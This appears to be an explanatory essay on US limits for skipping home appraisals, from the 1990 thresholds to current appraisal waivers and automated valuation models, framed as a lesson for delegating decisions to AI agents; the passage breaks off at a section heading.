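# Thresholds for Automated Home Valuation in Mortgage Lending, and What They Suggest About Delegating Decisions to AI Agents

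## What a home valuation is for and who sets the limits on automating it

A home valuation is an estimate of what a house would sell for. Mortgage lenders obtain one before they lend because the house is the collateral for the loan. If the borrower stops paying, the lender can take the house and sell it to recover its money. In the United States, the estimate has traditionally come from an appraiser, who studies the property and recent sales of similar ones. Since 1990, US regulators have let lenders do without a licensed appraiser below certain limits, and lenders increasingly rely on a statistical model, without anyone visiting the house.

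Those limits are a long record of how people have decided how much of a judgement to automate, and when to automate more. Companies that deploy AI agents, which are software that acts on its own to pursue a goal, now face a similar decision with much less experience. How much they can learn from mortgage lending depends on some details of it that are easy to get wrong.

### How an overstated value becomes a loss

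Lenders look first at whether the borrower can repay, and the property's value starts to matter when the borrower doesn't. The *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*, which the Federal Reserve and four other agencies issued in 2010, call ability to repay "the primary consideration" but say the lender must also consider the property's value.

If a buyer agrees to pay $400,000 for a house, puts down $80,000 and borrows $320,000, the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the loan divided by the value of the property, is 80%. Suppose she loses her job within the year, having repaid almost none of the loan, and the lender forecloses. If legal fees, repairs and commission take a round 10% of the sale price, a sale at $400,000 leaves $360,000, enough to repay the lender's $320,000 and return $40,000 to the borrower. The lender breaks even at a sale price of about $355,600, so the house can lose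 about 11% of its value before the lender loses anything.

Now suppose the $400,000 valuation was wrong and the house would have sold for only $340,000. The loan file looks the same, but the true LTV is 94%. The sale nets $306,000 and the lender loses $14,000, even though house prices have not moved. If prices have also fallen by 10%, the sale nets $275,400 and the lender loses $44,600. A correct valuation would have prevented both losses. At 80% of $340,000, the lender would have lent only $272,000, which the sale would have covered even after the fall in prices.

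A valuation that is too low hurts the borrower instead. If the lender's valuation is $370,000, an 80% loan is $296,000, and the buyer must find another $24,000, renegotiate or give up the house.

An overstated value costs the lender nothing as long as the borrower keeps paying. Even after a default, an 18% rise in prices would have lifted the $340,000 house to $400,000 and hidden the mistake. Low losses in good years are so weak evidence that valuations were sound, and the errors tend to surface together when prices fall. US bank regulators made a related point in *Frequently Asked Questions on the Appraisal Regulations* (2018), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They wrote that past crises had shown that poorly managed real estate lending, including failure to value property properly, can lead to higher loan losses and bank failures.

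It is less clear whether a valuation also protects the buyer. The buyer in the example overpaid by $60,000, so she seems to have an interest in a correct figure. But when regulators asked for comments on a higher threshold, some supporters argued that no kind of valuation protects consumers, because it arrives after the buyer has signed the purchase contract. Opponents answered that first-time buyers, who often put most of their savings into the deposit, are least able to absorb a mistake. The regulators printed both views in the Federal Register (2019) and sided entirely with neither, holding that appraisals and less formal valuations can both protect consumers.

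### From a full appraisal to a waiver

Lenders can value a home in several ways, which the table lists roughly from the most human work to the least. Some of these methods belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ("the Enterprises"), the government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee many US mortgages.

| Method | Who sees the house | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional appraisal | The appraiser, normally inside and out | The appraiser's opinion |
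| Hybrid appraisal | A trained third party, such as a real estate agent | The appraiser's opinion, based on the visitor's data |
| Desktop appraisal | Nobody makes a visit for the appraisal | The appraiser's opinion, based on records and on what owners or agents supply |
| Property data collection without an appraisal | A trained third party | The lender's stated value, after an Enterprise has tested it by model |
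| Evaluation | Varies; the bank must establish the property's condition somehow | A bank employee or outside provider, sometimes using a model |
| Automated valuation model (AVM) alone | Nobody | A computer model working from sales, property and other data |
| Appraisal waiver | Nobody | The lender's stated value, after an Enterprise has tested it by model |

An appraisal is an opinion of market value by a state-licensed or certified appraiser working to professional standards. It usually includes an interior visit, but regulators noted in the Federal Register that the standards do not require appraisers to inspect the property and that some send other people to do it. Congress set a stricter rule for "higher-priced" mortgages, those with interest rates well above the market. Before making one, a lender must obtain a written appraisal based on a physical visit to the interior, unless the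 loan is very small (Federal Reserve, 2025).

In a hybrid appraisal, a real estate agent, insurance inspector or other trained visitor records the features and condition of the house, and an appraiser who may never have seen it works out the value (Fannie Mae, *Hybrid Appraisals*, 2025). A desktop appraisal is done without a visit. Fannie Mae lets the homeowner or would-be borrower supply information for it, so part of the description can come from someone who wants the loan to go through. The lender remains responsible for the accuracy of the description.

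In property data collection, a collector visits the home instead of an appraiser. The collector takes photographs, draws a floor plan on a phone or tablet and certifies that the record is accurate, but gives no opinion of the home's value.

An evaluation is the less formal estimate that US banks must obtain when a loan is exempt from the appraisal requirement. The person who prepares it needs relevant knowledge but no licence. Examples in the Federal Reserve guidelines include appraisers, lending professionals, agricultural extension agents and foresters. One commenter on the 2019 rule said that an evaluation costs 20 to 50 percent as much as a comparable appraisal and takes one to five days, compared with five to twenty-one days for an appraisal. The regulators acknowledged that they had little data of their own on cost or delivery time.

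The name "appraisal waiver" is slightly misleading, because the loan still has a value attached to it. Fannie Mae's *Value Acceptance* (2025) explains that the lender enters a figure in Fannie Mae's underwriting software, using the contract price for a purchase or the lender's or borrower's own estimate for a refinancing. The software compares the case with a database of millions of past appraisals and, if the result is good enough, offers to accept the figure without an appraisal. In the example, the $400,000 contract price would become the value. A purchase price is at least negotiated between a buyer and a seller, whereas a refinancing has no seller and the estimate comes from the lender or the borrower, who both want the loan.

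Freddie Mac calls its version "automated collateral evaluation". Fannie Mae has preferred "value acceptance" since March 2023, when Fannie Mae (2023) announced that it was "moving away from implying that an appraisal is a default requirement". Fannie Mae's *More innovative, efficient ways to establish a property’s market value* reports that 5.34 million loans used a waiver, with or without property data collection, between January 2018 and June 2026. It puts borrowers' savings at $3 billion, roughly the number of loans multiplied by an appraisal fee of $550. That figure covers only fees and does not subtract any losses from wrong values.

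### Two systems of limits

Two separate sets of rules govern when a US lender may skip an appraisal, and people often confuse them.

A 1989 law known as Title XI generally requires federally regulated institutions to get an appraisal by a licensed or certified appraiser for real estate loans, but it lets bank regulators exempt loans up to a size they choose. Since October 2019, that threshold has been $400,000 for a loan on a single property with one to four homes. It applies to the loan amount, not the house price, so a buyer with a 20% deposit can purchase a $500,000 house without exceeding it. The threshold covers banks and their subsidiaries but not independent mortgage companies.

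The Enterprises set eligibility limits for the loans they buy, unrelated to the $400,000 figure. These limits cover LTV, property type and property value. In September 2025, for instance, Fannie Mae considered waivers on purchases of one-unit main homes priced under $1 million, at up to 90% LTV. A loan within the limits may still get no waiver offer, because the software decides case by case. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates both companies, approved their current waiver programs before launch.

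The bank regulators' appraisal rule exempts loans that qualify for sale to an Enterprise or that a government agency insures. For those loans, a bank follows the appraisal rules of the buyer or insurer instead. So a $700,000 loan on a $900,000 house can close without an appraisal if Fannie Mae offers a waiver, even though the loan is far above the $400,000 threshold. A bank that makes a loan of the same size on terms the Enterprises would not accept generally has to hire an appraiser. Because the exemption depends on whether a loan *qualifies* for sale, a bank that can document this may use it even for a loan it keeps. The usual shorthand, that the dollar threshold covers loans banks keep and the eligibility limits cover loans the Enterprises buy, is therefore inexact but close enough for most purposes.

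If the lender sells the $320,000 loan to Fannie Mae, the software may offer an appraisal waiver, because the 80% LTV and $400,000 price are well within the limits. If a bank keeps the loan and relies on the dollar threshold, it needs no appraiser.

A loan that the threshold exempts from an appraisal still needs an evaluation, and the exemption does not by itself authorise a bank to rely on a model alone. Under the Federal Reserve guidelines, a bank may use an AVM in an evaluation only if the result accounts for the property's actual physical condition, and it may not simply assume that condition is "average". A bank that skips the inspection must be able to show how it established the condition. Banks should also set minimum confidence scores for each model, test models against sale prices that were not available to the model, and prevent "value shopping", which means running several models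 and keeping the most convenient answer.

It is debatable how binding all this is. The regulation requires only an "appropriate evaluation" consistent with safe and sound banking, and the OCC document describes the guidelines as a framework rather than a set of requirements. But examiners use the guidelines to review banks' evaluation programs and can order an appraisal where they see a problem. The result is a little odd, since a bank relying on the threshold for a modest loan needs some evidence of the house's condition, while a waiver on a $900,000 house may rest on nothing more recent than an old appraisal in a database.

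Lenders can also be stricter than either system requires. In a five-year review of large lenders, the regulators reported in the Federal Register that these lenders had ordered appraisals on 74% of the home loans they kept that were at or below the threshold, then $250,000. The regulators attributed this to caution, which is probably part of the reason, but they also noted that lenders order appraisals to keep the option of selling a loan later. The figure does not cover small banks. For loans sold to the Enterprises, a lender must turn down a waiver if it has reason to believe an appraisal is warranted, and a mortgage insurer can insist on one.

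### Who decides, who checks and who pays

From here on, "delegation" means an arrangement that sets who decides, within what limit, who checks the decision, and who bears the loss if it is wrong. Changing any of these changes the arrangement, even if the model stays the same.

When a bank keeps a loan of up to $400,000 based on an evaluation, its staff or contractor decides the home's value, perhaps with a model's help, and the bank bears any loss. Reviewers independent of the loan sales staff check the work, and government examiners check the reviewers.

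When a loan qualifies for an appraisal waiver, Fannie Mae's software decides whether the lender's figure for the house's value is acceptable, and FHFA monitors how often the company offers waivers and how risky the offers look. A waiver also changes who bears the loss if the figure is wrong. Ordinarily, a lender that sells a loan to an Enterprise (Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac) gives "representations and warranties", assurances that the loan meets the Enterprise's standards. If they prove false, the Enterprise can make the lender buy the loan back. When a lender accepts a waiver, Fannie Mae gives up that remedy for the value, condition and marketability of the house, though the lender is still responsible for the other data it submitted. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *An Overview of Enterprise Appraisal Waivers* (2018) described the wider policy of relief for lenders as potentially shifting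 some risk from them to the Enterprises. The inspector general judged the risk from waivers small at the time because the programs were modest and their eligibility standards strict.

For hybrid appraisals, Fannie Mae offers the lender relief from liability for the appraised value only if its automated review gives the appraisal a risk score of 2.5 or less. The software therefore helps determine who pays when a human makes a mistake in the appraisal.

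Who bears the loss affects how carefully anyone checks the price. A lender that might have to buy back the $320,000 loan has a reason to doubt a $400,000 price. With relief from that obligation, it has less reason to, and it still earns its fee when the loan closes.

By law, changes to the dollar threshold should rest on evidence. The bank regulators must find in writing that a new level does not threaten the safety and soundness of financial institutions, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must agree that it gives home buyers reasonable protection. Rising prices may also explain changes to the limits. A fixed dollar limit covers fewer houses every year that prices rise, so an increase may only offset inflation. Regulators already adjust the small-loan exemption for higher-priced mortgages each year in line with consumer prices; the OCC's *Agencies Announce Dollar Thresholds for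 Smaller Loan Exemption from Appraisal Requirements* (2025) put it at $34,200 for 2026, up from $33,500.

On March 13, 2026, President Trump ordered the banking agencies to make mortgages easier to get, partly by modernizing the appraisal rules. In August the American Bankers Association and two other industry groups asked for a higher threshold (*ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They proposed $625,000, rising each year with house prices, with evaluations still mandatory, according to the Independent Community Bankers of America, another of the three groups (ICBA, 2026). The Appraisal Institute and its allies replied that the agencies should first find out what the 2019 increase did. Banks stand to save time and money from a higher threshold, and appraisers stand to lose work. But the appraisers' demand raises a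 question about every change since 1990. Did the people who loosened the limit know more about errors and losses than before, were they catching up with house prices, or were they giving in to those who wanted loans to close faster?

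## The first dollar thresholds, 1989 to 1994

The appraisal requirement was less than a year old when regulators made the first exemptions from it. Congress had passed it after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, failed. Thrifts take deposits and lend mainly on real estate. The federal government insured their deposits, so much of the loss fell on the public. In 1986 the House Committee on Government Operations reported that fraudulent appraisals had done much to weaken and eventually bring down major lenders. *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (Hsing, 1994), testimony for Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes Title XI of the 1989 reform act, FIRREA, as the response to these problems.

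Title XI mostly governed who could carry out appraisals and how. Appraisals had to be in writing and follow uniform standards, and appraisers had to have demonstrated competence and work under effective supervision. States had to license appraisers, with a higher "certified" grade for harder work. In California in 1994, both grades required 2,000 hours of experience, but the licensed grade required 75 hours of classes and the certified grade required 165.

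Title XI also covered home loans, which may not have needed this remedy. In *Real Estate Appraisals* (1994), published in the Federal Register, bank regulators defended exempting more of these loans by arguing that much of the thrifts' losses had come from large speculative projects such as offices, condominiums and apartments. The regulators and the House committee may both have been right, since a false appraisal can ruin a small thrift if the property is an office block, but usually not if it is a single house.

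Title XI applies to "federally related transactions", which it defines partly as transactions that require the services of an appraiser. Congress did not list those transactions, and the regulators concluded that they could decide which ones qualified.

### From $15,000 to $100,000

In its first proposal, *Appraisal Standards for Federally Related Transactions* (1990), the Federal Reserve Board suggested requiring lenders to use a licensed or certified appraiser for almost any transaction above $15,000.

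Lenders thought the $15,000 limit was far too low. In *Appraisals and Requirements for Insurance* (1990), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) reported 117 comments on its own version of the proposal, most of them from credit unions. Thirteen commenters thought $15,000 was right, but most of those who discussed the limit wanted a higher one. They cited the cost of appraisals, the delay and the wide variation in house prices across the country. Several added that credit unions could already lend more than $15,000 without collateral, and that small home loans had caused very few losses. The point about collateral is a good one, because a lender willing to lend $15,000 without any has little need for a precise value for the house.

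Some commenters suggested exempting loans below a certain LTV instead, which would have tied the limit more closely to risk. The $340,000 house that a lender had valued at $400,000 would still be worth far more than a 50% loan of $200,000. But LTV depends on the valuation, so an inflated value can make a loan look eligible. The NCUA considered the idea and decided that a higher dollar limit of $50,000 would be enough.

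The other regulators split between $100,000 and $50,000. The Federal Reserve Board adopted $100,000 on June 28, 1990. On July 24 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, and the Resolution Trust Corporation, which was winding up failed thrifts, announced that their boards had also approved $100,000 (FDIC and RTC (1990)). In the same announcement their chairman, William Seidman, called real estate problems "a major cause of bank and thrift failures". But the rules the two agencies later published set the threshold at $50,000, and Hsing's testimony does not explain the change. The Office of Thrift Supervision (1990) also chose $50,000. It told thrifts that its rule was the same as the other agencies', although the Federal Reserve's limit was twice as high.

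| When | Who | Exempt up to |
|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | Proposal by the regulators | $15,000 |
| June 1990 | Federal Reserve Board | $100,000 |
| July and August 1990 | FDIC, OCC, Office of Thrift Supervision, RTC and NCUA | $50,000 |
| March and April 1992 | FDIC, OCC and Office of Thrift Supervision, with the RTC following later | $100,000 |
| June 1994 | Federal Reserve Board, FDIC, OCC and Office of Thrift Supervision | $250,000 |

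According to Hsing, every regulator justified its limit by the low loss rates on loans below it. The same reason therefore supported both $50,000 and $100,000. Low loss rates on small loans are a fair argument for having a threshold, but they are little help in deciding where to set it.

Banks under the lower limit pressed for the higher one. More than 950 bankers wrote to the FDIC complaining about expense and delay, according to the trade publication BankersOnline, and in March 1992 the FDIC's board raised its limit back to $100,000. The OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision made the same change that spring, while the NCUA kept its limit at $50,000.

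LaWare (1992), a Federal Reserve governor, explained the figure in a speech that October. He said the agencies wanted to spare homeowners and small businesses the cost of appraisals, and had not found bad appraisals for home loans to be a significant cause of bank failures. He also compared the limit with median home prices in 1990, which were $95,500 for existing homes and $122,900 for new ones. A buyer who put 20% down on the median new home would have borrowed $98,320, just under the limit. In about two years, the exemption had grown from covering loans roughly the size of a car loan to covering the mortgage on an ordinary new house.

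### The test that Congress attached

Appraisers argued that Congress had meant every real estate transaction to have an appraisal, and one of their organizations sued some of the regulators. In October 1992, Congress sided with the regulators by passing an amendment that lets them set a threshold if they determine in writing that it does not threaten the safety and soundness of financial institutions. (The agencies later dated its passage to December, but LaWare told his audience on October 27 that the bill had passed and was awaiting the President's signature.)

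This test requires regulators to consider whether lenders will remain sound, but not to show that valuations will be as accurate without an appraiser or that home buyers will be no worse off. Consumer protection became a second test only in 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act required the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to agree as well (Federal Register, 2018).

The original test is fairly easy for home loans to pass. Each loan is small relative to a bank's capital, so overvaluing a few houses will not make the bank fail. The larger danger is that many errors surface at the same time in a downturn.

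### The increase to $250,000

In June 1993 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision proposed raising the threshold to $250,000. They had announced in March that they would re-examine the appraisal rules to cut banks' costs and make credit easier to get. Some lenders reported that appraisal fees on commercial loans between $100,000 and $250,000 could reach 5% of the loan. Small-town banks also had trouble finding appraisers, and one bank told GAO that the nearest was 40 miles away.

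The cost argument was weaker for home loans. At the institutions GAO visited, a home appraisal cost $150 to $450, and an evaluation cost between nothing and $175. Even $450 is less than 0.5% of a $100,000 loan. Yet the agencies, which defended the new threshold largely as help for small businesses, expected home loans to be the largest group it would exempt.

The $250,000 threshold would cover most home loans, although officials called it "de minimis", meaning too small to matter. The agencies estimated that loans below $100,000 made up 33% of the money lent to buy existing homes and that loans between $100,000 and $250,000 made up another 49%, so the higher threshold would cover 82% of that lending. For new homes, it would cover 85%. By number, over 90% of homes sold in the first half of 1993 had mortgages of $250,000 or less.

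The change was smaller than these figures suggest. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and other large buyers still required appraisals, and they had bought about 63% of the home mortgages made in 1992. The agencies counted this requirement among the protections that made a higher threshold safe. Hsing pointed out that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not then buy single-family loans above about $203,000, so their rules did not cover loans between that figure and $250,000. The protection also depended on the two companies continuing to require appraisals, and they have since waived that requirement for many loans.

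### What the agencies knew about losses

The proposal drew more than 19,000 comment letters, though the four agencies counted letters separately, so someone who wrote to all four could be counted four times. About 70% of the letters came from appraisers, who almost unanimously opposed the higher threshold. Many appraisers warned that the failures of the 1980s would happen again. They also feared losing work, and the agencies answered that licensed appraisers could still prepare evaluations.

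The agencies' best evidence on losses was that home loans were much safer than other real estate loans. In 1992 commercial banks wrote off 0.23% of their home loans, after recoveries, compared with 3.54% of construction loans. The 1991 figure for home loans, 0.20%, is more useful because lenders had made most of those loans before Title XI took effect. Home lending had evidently been fairly safe before the law required licensed appraisers. This is weaker evidence that it would be safe without appraisals, because many lenders had used unlicensed appraisers before 1990.

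The agencies also relied on experience with the $100,000 threshold, which they said had posed no risk. But the Federal Reserve had used that limit for less than four years and the others for about two, a short time for bad loans to show up. Surveys of senior bank examiners covered a longer period. The agencies reported that, with a few possible exceptions, examiners knew of no bank or thrift that had failed or lost heavily because of poor appraisals on loans up to $250,000. The exceptions included fewer than six thrift failures over twelve years in one region. Hsing gave a less reassuring account of the same surveys, reporting that three regional directors at the Office of Thrift Supervision said inadequate appraisals on loans below $250,000 had contributed to significant losses.

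No agency had comprehensive loss rates by loan size. The regulators told GAO that collecting them would have burdened the industry too much. When they asked lenders for figures, only 74 letters included any. Among those lenders, the 1992 loss rate was 0.11% on home loans of $250,000 or less and 0.13% on larger ones. The agencies conceded that the sample was too small to support conclusions about the whole industry.

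Mortgage insurers, which pay part of a lender's loss when a borrower defaults, opposed the increase and blamed inadequate appraisals for a significant share of their claims. The agencies responded that, in the insurers' own data, loans below $100,000 and loans between $100,000 and $250,000 had produced claims at similar rates in most years, while loans above $250,000 had usually done worse. They also objected that the insurers had not disclosed the average LTV of these loans, which could affect losses. The objection was fair, but the agencies' own loss rates did not separate loans by LTV either.

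Critics asked for a proper study. The agencies replied that Congress had not required one, and that too many other things affect losses for a study to isolate the effect of appraisals. The second point is only partly convincing. From late 1990 until spring 1992, banks supervised by the Federal Reserve did not need an appraiser for loans between $50,000 and $100,000, but most other banks did. Regulators could have compared how those loans performed at the two groups of banks, though the comparison would have been rough and would have required figures by loan size, which nobody was collecting.

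Other critics wanted the agencies to wait. The White House budget office had advised in August 1992 against going above $100,000 for commercial property "at this time", and Congress had ordered two GAO studies of the threshold, the second due in October 1995. The agencies answered that they now had another year's experience, that every state had put its licensing system in place, and that Congress had not told them to wait for GAO. They added that they could amend the rule again if problems appeared. Hsing preliminarily found in March 1994 that the risk to the deposit insurance funds was unknown and perhaps impossible to quantify.

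The agencies took a firmer position on home buyers than they would in 2019. They themselves argued that a bank's valuation comes too late to protect the buyer, and added that anyone who wanted an independent opinion could pay for one.

### Evaluations as the condition

The new threshold took effect on June 7, 1994. The agencies found it safe, relying heavily on the requirement that a bank obtain an evaluation for any loan the threshold exempted. They expected local lenders to know property values well and houses in this price range to be fairly simple to value.

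How much protection this gave depended on what banks counted as an evaluation, which varied. GAO staff visited 14 banks and thrifts. One produced evaluations that resembled appraisals, while at another a loan officer based the assessment only on the property's exterior. Hsing could not establish how evaluations compared with appraisals in quality. The agencies said that borrowers would be able to see an evaluation, but two of the institutions told GAO that their policy was not to provide copies. Borrowers could also complain to the state about a licensed appraiser, but not about an unlicensed evaluator.

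GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1994), published two weeks before the final rule, concluded that regulators had set no minimum standards for evaluators' qualifications or independence, or for what an evaluation should contain. The Federal Reserve and the other three agencies issued new guidelines on October 27, nearly five months after the higher threshold took effect. GAO accepted that the guidelines met its recommendation on minimum standards. It had also asked for specific procedures so that examiners would check evaluations consistently. The FDIC declined, saying its existing manuals were specific enough.

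The agencies kept some power to tighten the limit for individual lenders. They could order any bank to obtain appraisals, and the Office of Thrift Supervision said it would hold troubled thrifts to $100,000. Whether a loan needed an appraisal therefore depended partly on the lender's condition as well as the loan's size. The agencies also promised to reassess the $250,000 threshold if it caused problems. They left it unchanged for home loans until 2019, when they raised it to $400,000.

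## Valuation models and the measurement of their error, 1995 to 2007

In 1994, bank regulators counted on evaluations by people, such as a loan officer who knew the town. Over the next decade, mortgage companies also began to use automated valuation models (AVMs). Whether a lender could safely skip an appraisal then depended on how wrong the model was likely to be and whether it was wrong about many houses at once.

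### Two ways to estimate a price

One way to value a house is to take its last sale price and adjust it for how much local prices have moved since. This requires a repeat-sales index, which measures price changes by comparing sales of the same house. Calhoun (1996), an economist at the office that then supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, described how the office built one from the two companies' loans. The office modified a method that the economists Karl Case and Robert Shiller proposed in 1989.

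Suppose one house sold for $200,000 in 1996 and $240,000 in 1998, and another sold for $300,000 in 1998 and $330,000 in 2000. Prices rose by 20% in the first two years and by 10% in the next two, so an index that starts at 100 in 1996 reaches 120 in 1998 and 132 in 2000. A third house that sold for $150,000 in 1996 would be worth about $198,000 in 2000.

With thousands of pairs, the price changes disagree, and a regression finds the index values that fit them best:

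log(later price) − log(earlier price) = I(later date) − I(earlier date) + error

Here, I is the logarithm of the index. Two sales ten years apart are a weaker guide to the market than two sales a year apart, because more can happen to the house in between. The statistician therefore estimates how the errors grow with the gap between sales, then runs the regression again with less weight on pairs with longer gaps.

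This method needs no description of the house, but it assumes the house has not changed. It will undervalue a house whose owner has added a bathroom and overvalue one whose owner has let the roof rot. It also cannot value a house with no recorded price.

Many of the "sales" in these indices are refinancings, where the price is only an appraiser's opinion. Freddie Mac, which publishes its own index, acknowledges that refinancing appraisals tend to contain more error than purchase appraisals. But leaving them out can make the sample very small in some places. If appraisers inflated refinancing values everywhere, the inflation would pass into the index and then into the models. An index can also change after a lender has used it. FHFA, which now publishes the government's index, uses more than 100 million sales and refinancings and revises its figures back to 1975 with each new batch of loans.

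The other method, hedonic regression, treats a house as a bundle of features and estimates what buyers pay for each. Jiang and Zhang, in *Collateral Value Uncertainty and Mortgage Credit Provision*, use this version:

p = η + f(x, t) + ε

In this equation, p is the logarithm of the sale price and η is the general price level in that county and month. The term f(x, t) is the contribution of the house's features, such as age, floor area and location, which can change over time, and ε is the part the features do not explain. If price rises with floor area to the power of 0.6, for example, a house 10% larger than its neighbour should sell for about 6% more.

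A hedonic model can value a house that has never sold. But it can use only recorded features, and tax records rarely list damp or a new kitchen.

### From Home Value Explorer to machine learning

Repeat-sales and hedonic models have different weaknesses, so a blend of the two can be more accurate than either. Freddie Mac's AVM, Home Value Explorer, blends estimates from both using a proprietary formula.

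A textbook way to blend two estimates is to give more weight to the one that is usually more accurate. If their errors are independent, with standard deviations of 12% and 16%, the best weights are 64% and 36%, and the blend's error has a standard deviation of 9.6%. The improvement in practice is probably smaller, because both estimates draw on many of the same local sales and will often be wrong in the same direction.

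Freddie Mac's *Home Value Explorer* (2022) includes a sample report on a four-bedroom house in Durham, North Carolina, that last sold for $177,000 in 2011. The model valued it at $389,041. Eight nearby houses had sold for between $285,000 and $400,000 over the previous year or so. All eight had less floor area, which may be why the estimate is close to the top of that range.

Nobody visited the Durham house to produce this figure. Freddie Mac's *Disclosure of HVE Valuation Data through the LPA Feedback Certificate* (2023) explains that the model assumes average condition and marketability. When Freddie Mac uses the model to decide on waivers, it adds other rules. It told the FHFA Office of Inspector General that these rules identify the vast majority of properties in poor condition. Other companies could also buy the model's valuations until Freddie Mac withdrew it from outside commercial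 use on July 31, 2025, according to Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-17* (2025).

The models of 2025 and 2026 still use both older methods. Idealogic, a software developer, describes current AVMs as blends of hedonic regression, repeat-sales indices and machine-learning techniques such as gradient-boosted decision trees. Gradient-boosted trees are long series of simple branching rules, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. They can pick up patterns that a statistician might not think to put in an equation, such as a second bathroom adding more value in one neighbourhood than in another. Other software scores a home's condition from listing photographs, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of the older models. It is least helpful for refinancing, because the house may not have been on the market for years.

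Vendors report large gains in accuracy. ATTOM, a property data company, announced a rebuilt AI model in 2026 and reported a median error of 2.9%, with more than 80% of valuations within 10% of the sale price. Another ATTOM model, which chose among several methods for each area, had about 70% within 10%, according to an undated description. The company tested one model against a decade of sales and the other against three years, so the difference is only a rough measure of progress.

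### The first waivers and the use of several models

Freddie Mac began waiving the traditional appraisal for some loans in 1999, and Fannie Mae followed in 2001 with its "property inspection waivers". According to the inspector general, both companies used an automated valuation model (AVM) to help decide which loans qualified. A qualifying loan might need no appraisal, or only a lesser check such as an exterior inspection.

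In October 2000, Freddie Mac announced that lenders could skip both the appraisal and the inspection on some loans for a $200 fee. *Freddie Mac Enhances Loan Prospector Tools* (2000), published by ALTA, the title insurers' trade association, reported that the fee also released the lender from its warranties on the property's value, condition and marketability. Freddie Mac was in effect selling insurance against a wrong valuation. It offered this only on loans its underwriting software had accepted, which excluded many of the borrowers most likely to default. It advertised savings of up to 40% on the cost of assessing the property, which suggests that lenders would otherwise have paid about $330.

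These programmes did not replace appraisers. GAO's 2011 testimony, *Residential Appraisals*, found that the five largest lenders had obtained appraisals for about 90% of the mortgages they made in 2009 and 2010, including 98% of purchase loans. For the rest, lenders generally checked the sale price or loan amount against an AVM. Banks relied on models more for home equity loans, which let owners borrow against a home they already have. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) reported that this was still largely true.

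Lenders that use AVMs often have access to several. In a simple arrangement known as a cascade, the lender requests a value from its preferred model and moves to the next if the first returns no value or too low a confidence score. A more elaborate version uses test results to rank the models separately for each area or type of house. Kennedy's company, AVMetrics, tests AVMs for lenders and sells such a ranking (Kennedy 2023). In an earlier submission to FHFA, Kennedy argued that ranking models this way improves accuracy and reduces overvaluations and the number of homes left without a value.

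The lender has to fix the order in which it uses its valuation models before it sees the results. If it always keeps the highest value, it will overvalue homes on average, even if each model is unbiased. With three unbiased models whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10%, the highest value will be about 8.5% too high on average.

### How to measure a model's error

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
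|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | Half of the estimates miss the sale price by less than this | 2.9% for the 2026 model from ATTOM |
| Share within 10% | Percentage of estimates no more than 10% above or below the sale price | About 70% for the older ATTOM model |
| Hit rate | Percentage of requests for which the model returns a value | 85% for Home Value Explorer in 2022 |
| Forecast standard deviation (FSD) | The AVM's own estimate of the spread of its percentage error on one house | 14% for the house in Durham |

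A vendor can improve the first two figures by refusing to value difficult houses, but this lowers the hit rate. None of the four shows whether a model tends to value houses too high or too low, so testers also average the errors, keeping their plus and minus signs. HouseCanary, another vendor, has proposed keeping this average between −2% and 2%.

The FSD is the most useful figure for a lender deciding on one loan, because it applies to a particular house. Jiang and Zhang calculate something similar by squaring the errors from their hedonic regression and running a second regression to find which features go with large errors. ICE's *Automated Valuation Models* (2025) describes a commercial version, in which ICE compares its valuations with recent sales, public records and listings to produce an FSD and a confidence score.

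Freddie Mac labels an FSD of up to 13% "high" confidence, up to 20% "medium" and up to 40% "low", so the Durham house got a medium score. Its report gave a low value of $339,232 and a high value of $446,143, each about one FSD from the estimate. If errors follow the normal, bell-shaped curve, about a third of such houses would sell outside that range.

Kennedy thinks forecast standard deviation (FSD) is a poor industry standard because many users struggle to understand it and its assumptions do not always hold. He prefers the share of valuations within 10% of the sale price, calculated for each area from the latest six months of sales. This measure is easier to check against actual prices, but an average for a whole postcode can hide a large error on a house unlike its neighbours.

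### Why the listing price flatters a model

AVMetrics sends vendors lists of 750,000 to 1.2 million recently sold homes each quarter. The vendors have 48 hours to return their valuations, and AVMetrics checks that none of the models had access to the sale prices.

Even so, a model may have had access to the house's list price. Homes usually sell for close to that price, so a model that moves its estimate towards it will do well in the test without being any better at valuing houses. Vendors call this "snapping" to the list price. Redfin, an online brokerage, reports a median error of 1.85% for homes on the market and 7.24% for other homes. To allow for this problem, HouseCanary's proposed standards would require at least 80% of estimates to be within 10% in a purchase test, but only 60% when the model produces its estimate before the listing.

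The pre-listing figure is more relevant for many loans, because a homeowner who refinances usually has no listing. According to HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy*, 98% to 99% of homes are off the market at any time. HouseCanary sells valuations and has an interest in tests that suit its model, but Kennedy has also changed his tests to keep models from anchoring on the listing price. He reports that most vendors consider the new method fairer.

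Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* recommends testing models against refinancing appraisals instead. Refinancing involves no listing, but this method treats the appraiser's opinion as the correct answer, so a model that reproduced appraisers' mistakes would score well.

Sale prices are also an imperfect benchmark. *Why Market Prices May Not Be the Best Benchmark* (2026) divides a sale price into the market value that could be estimated beforehand and an amount that depends on the particular buyer. The researchers compared house sale prices in Auckland, New Zealand, with AVM estimates and the council's valuations. The buyer's apparent gender was related to the gap between the AVM estimate and the sale price, but not to the gap between the AVM estimate and the council's valuation. They concluded that no model can remove the part of the error that depends on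 the buyer, because nobody knows beforehand who the buyer will be.

That may mean the error is not a flaw in the model, but it does not help the lender, who also has to sell a foreclosed home to one particular buyer at whatever price that buyer will pay.

### Which homes models value badly

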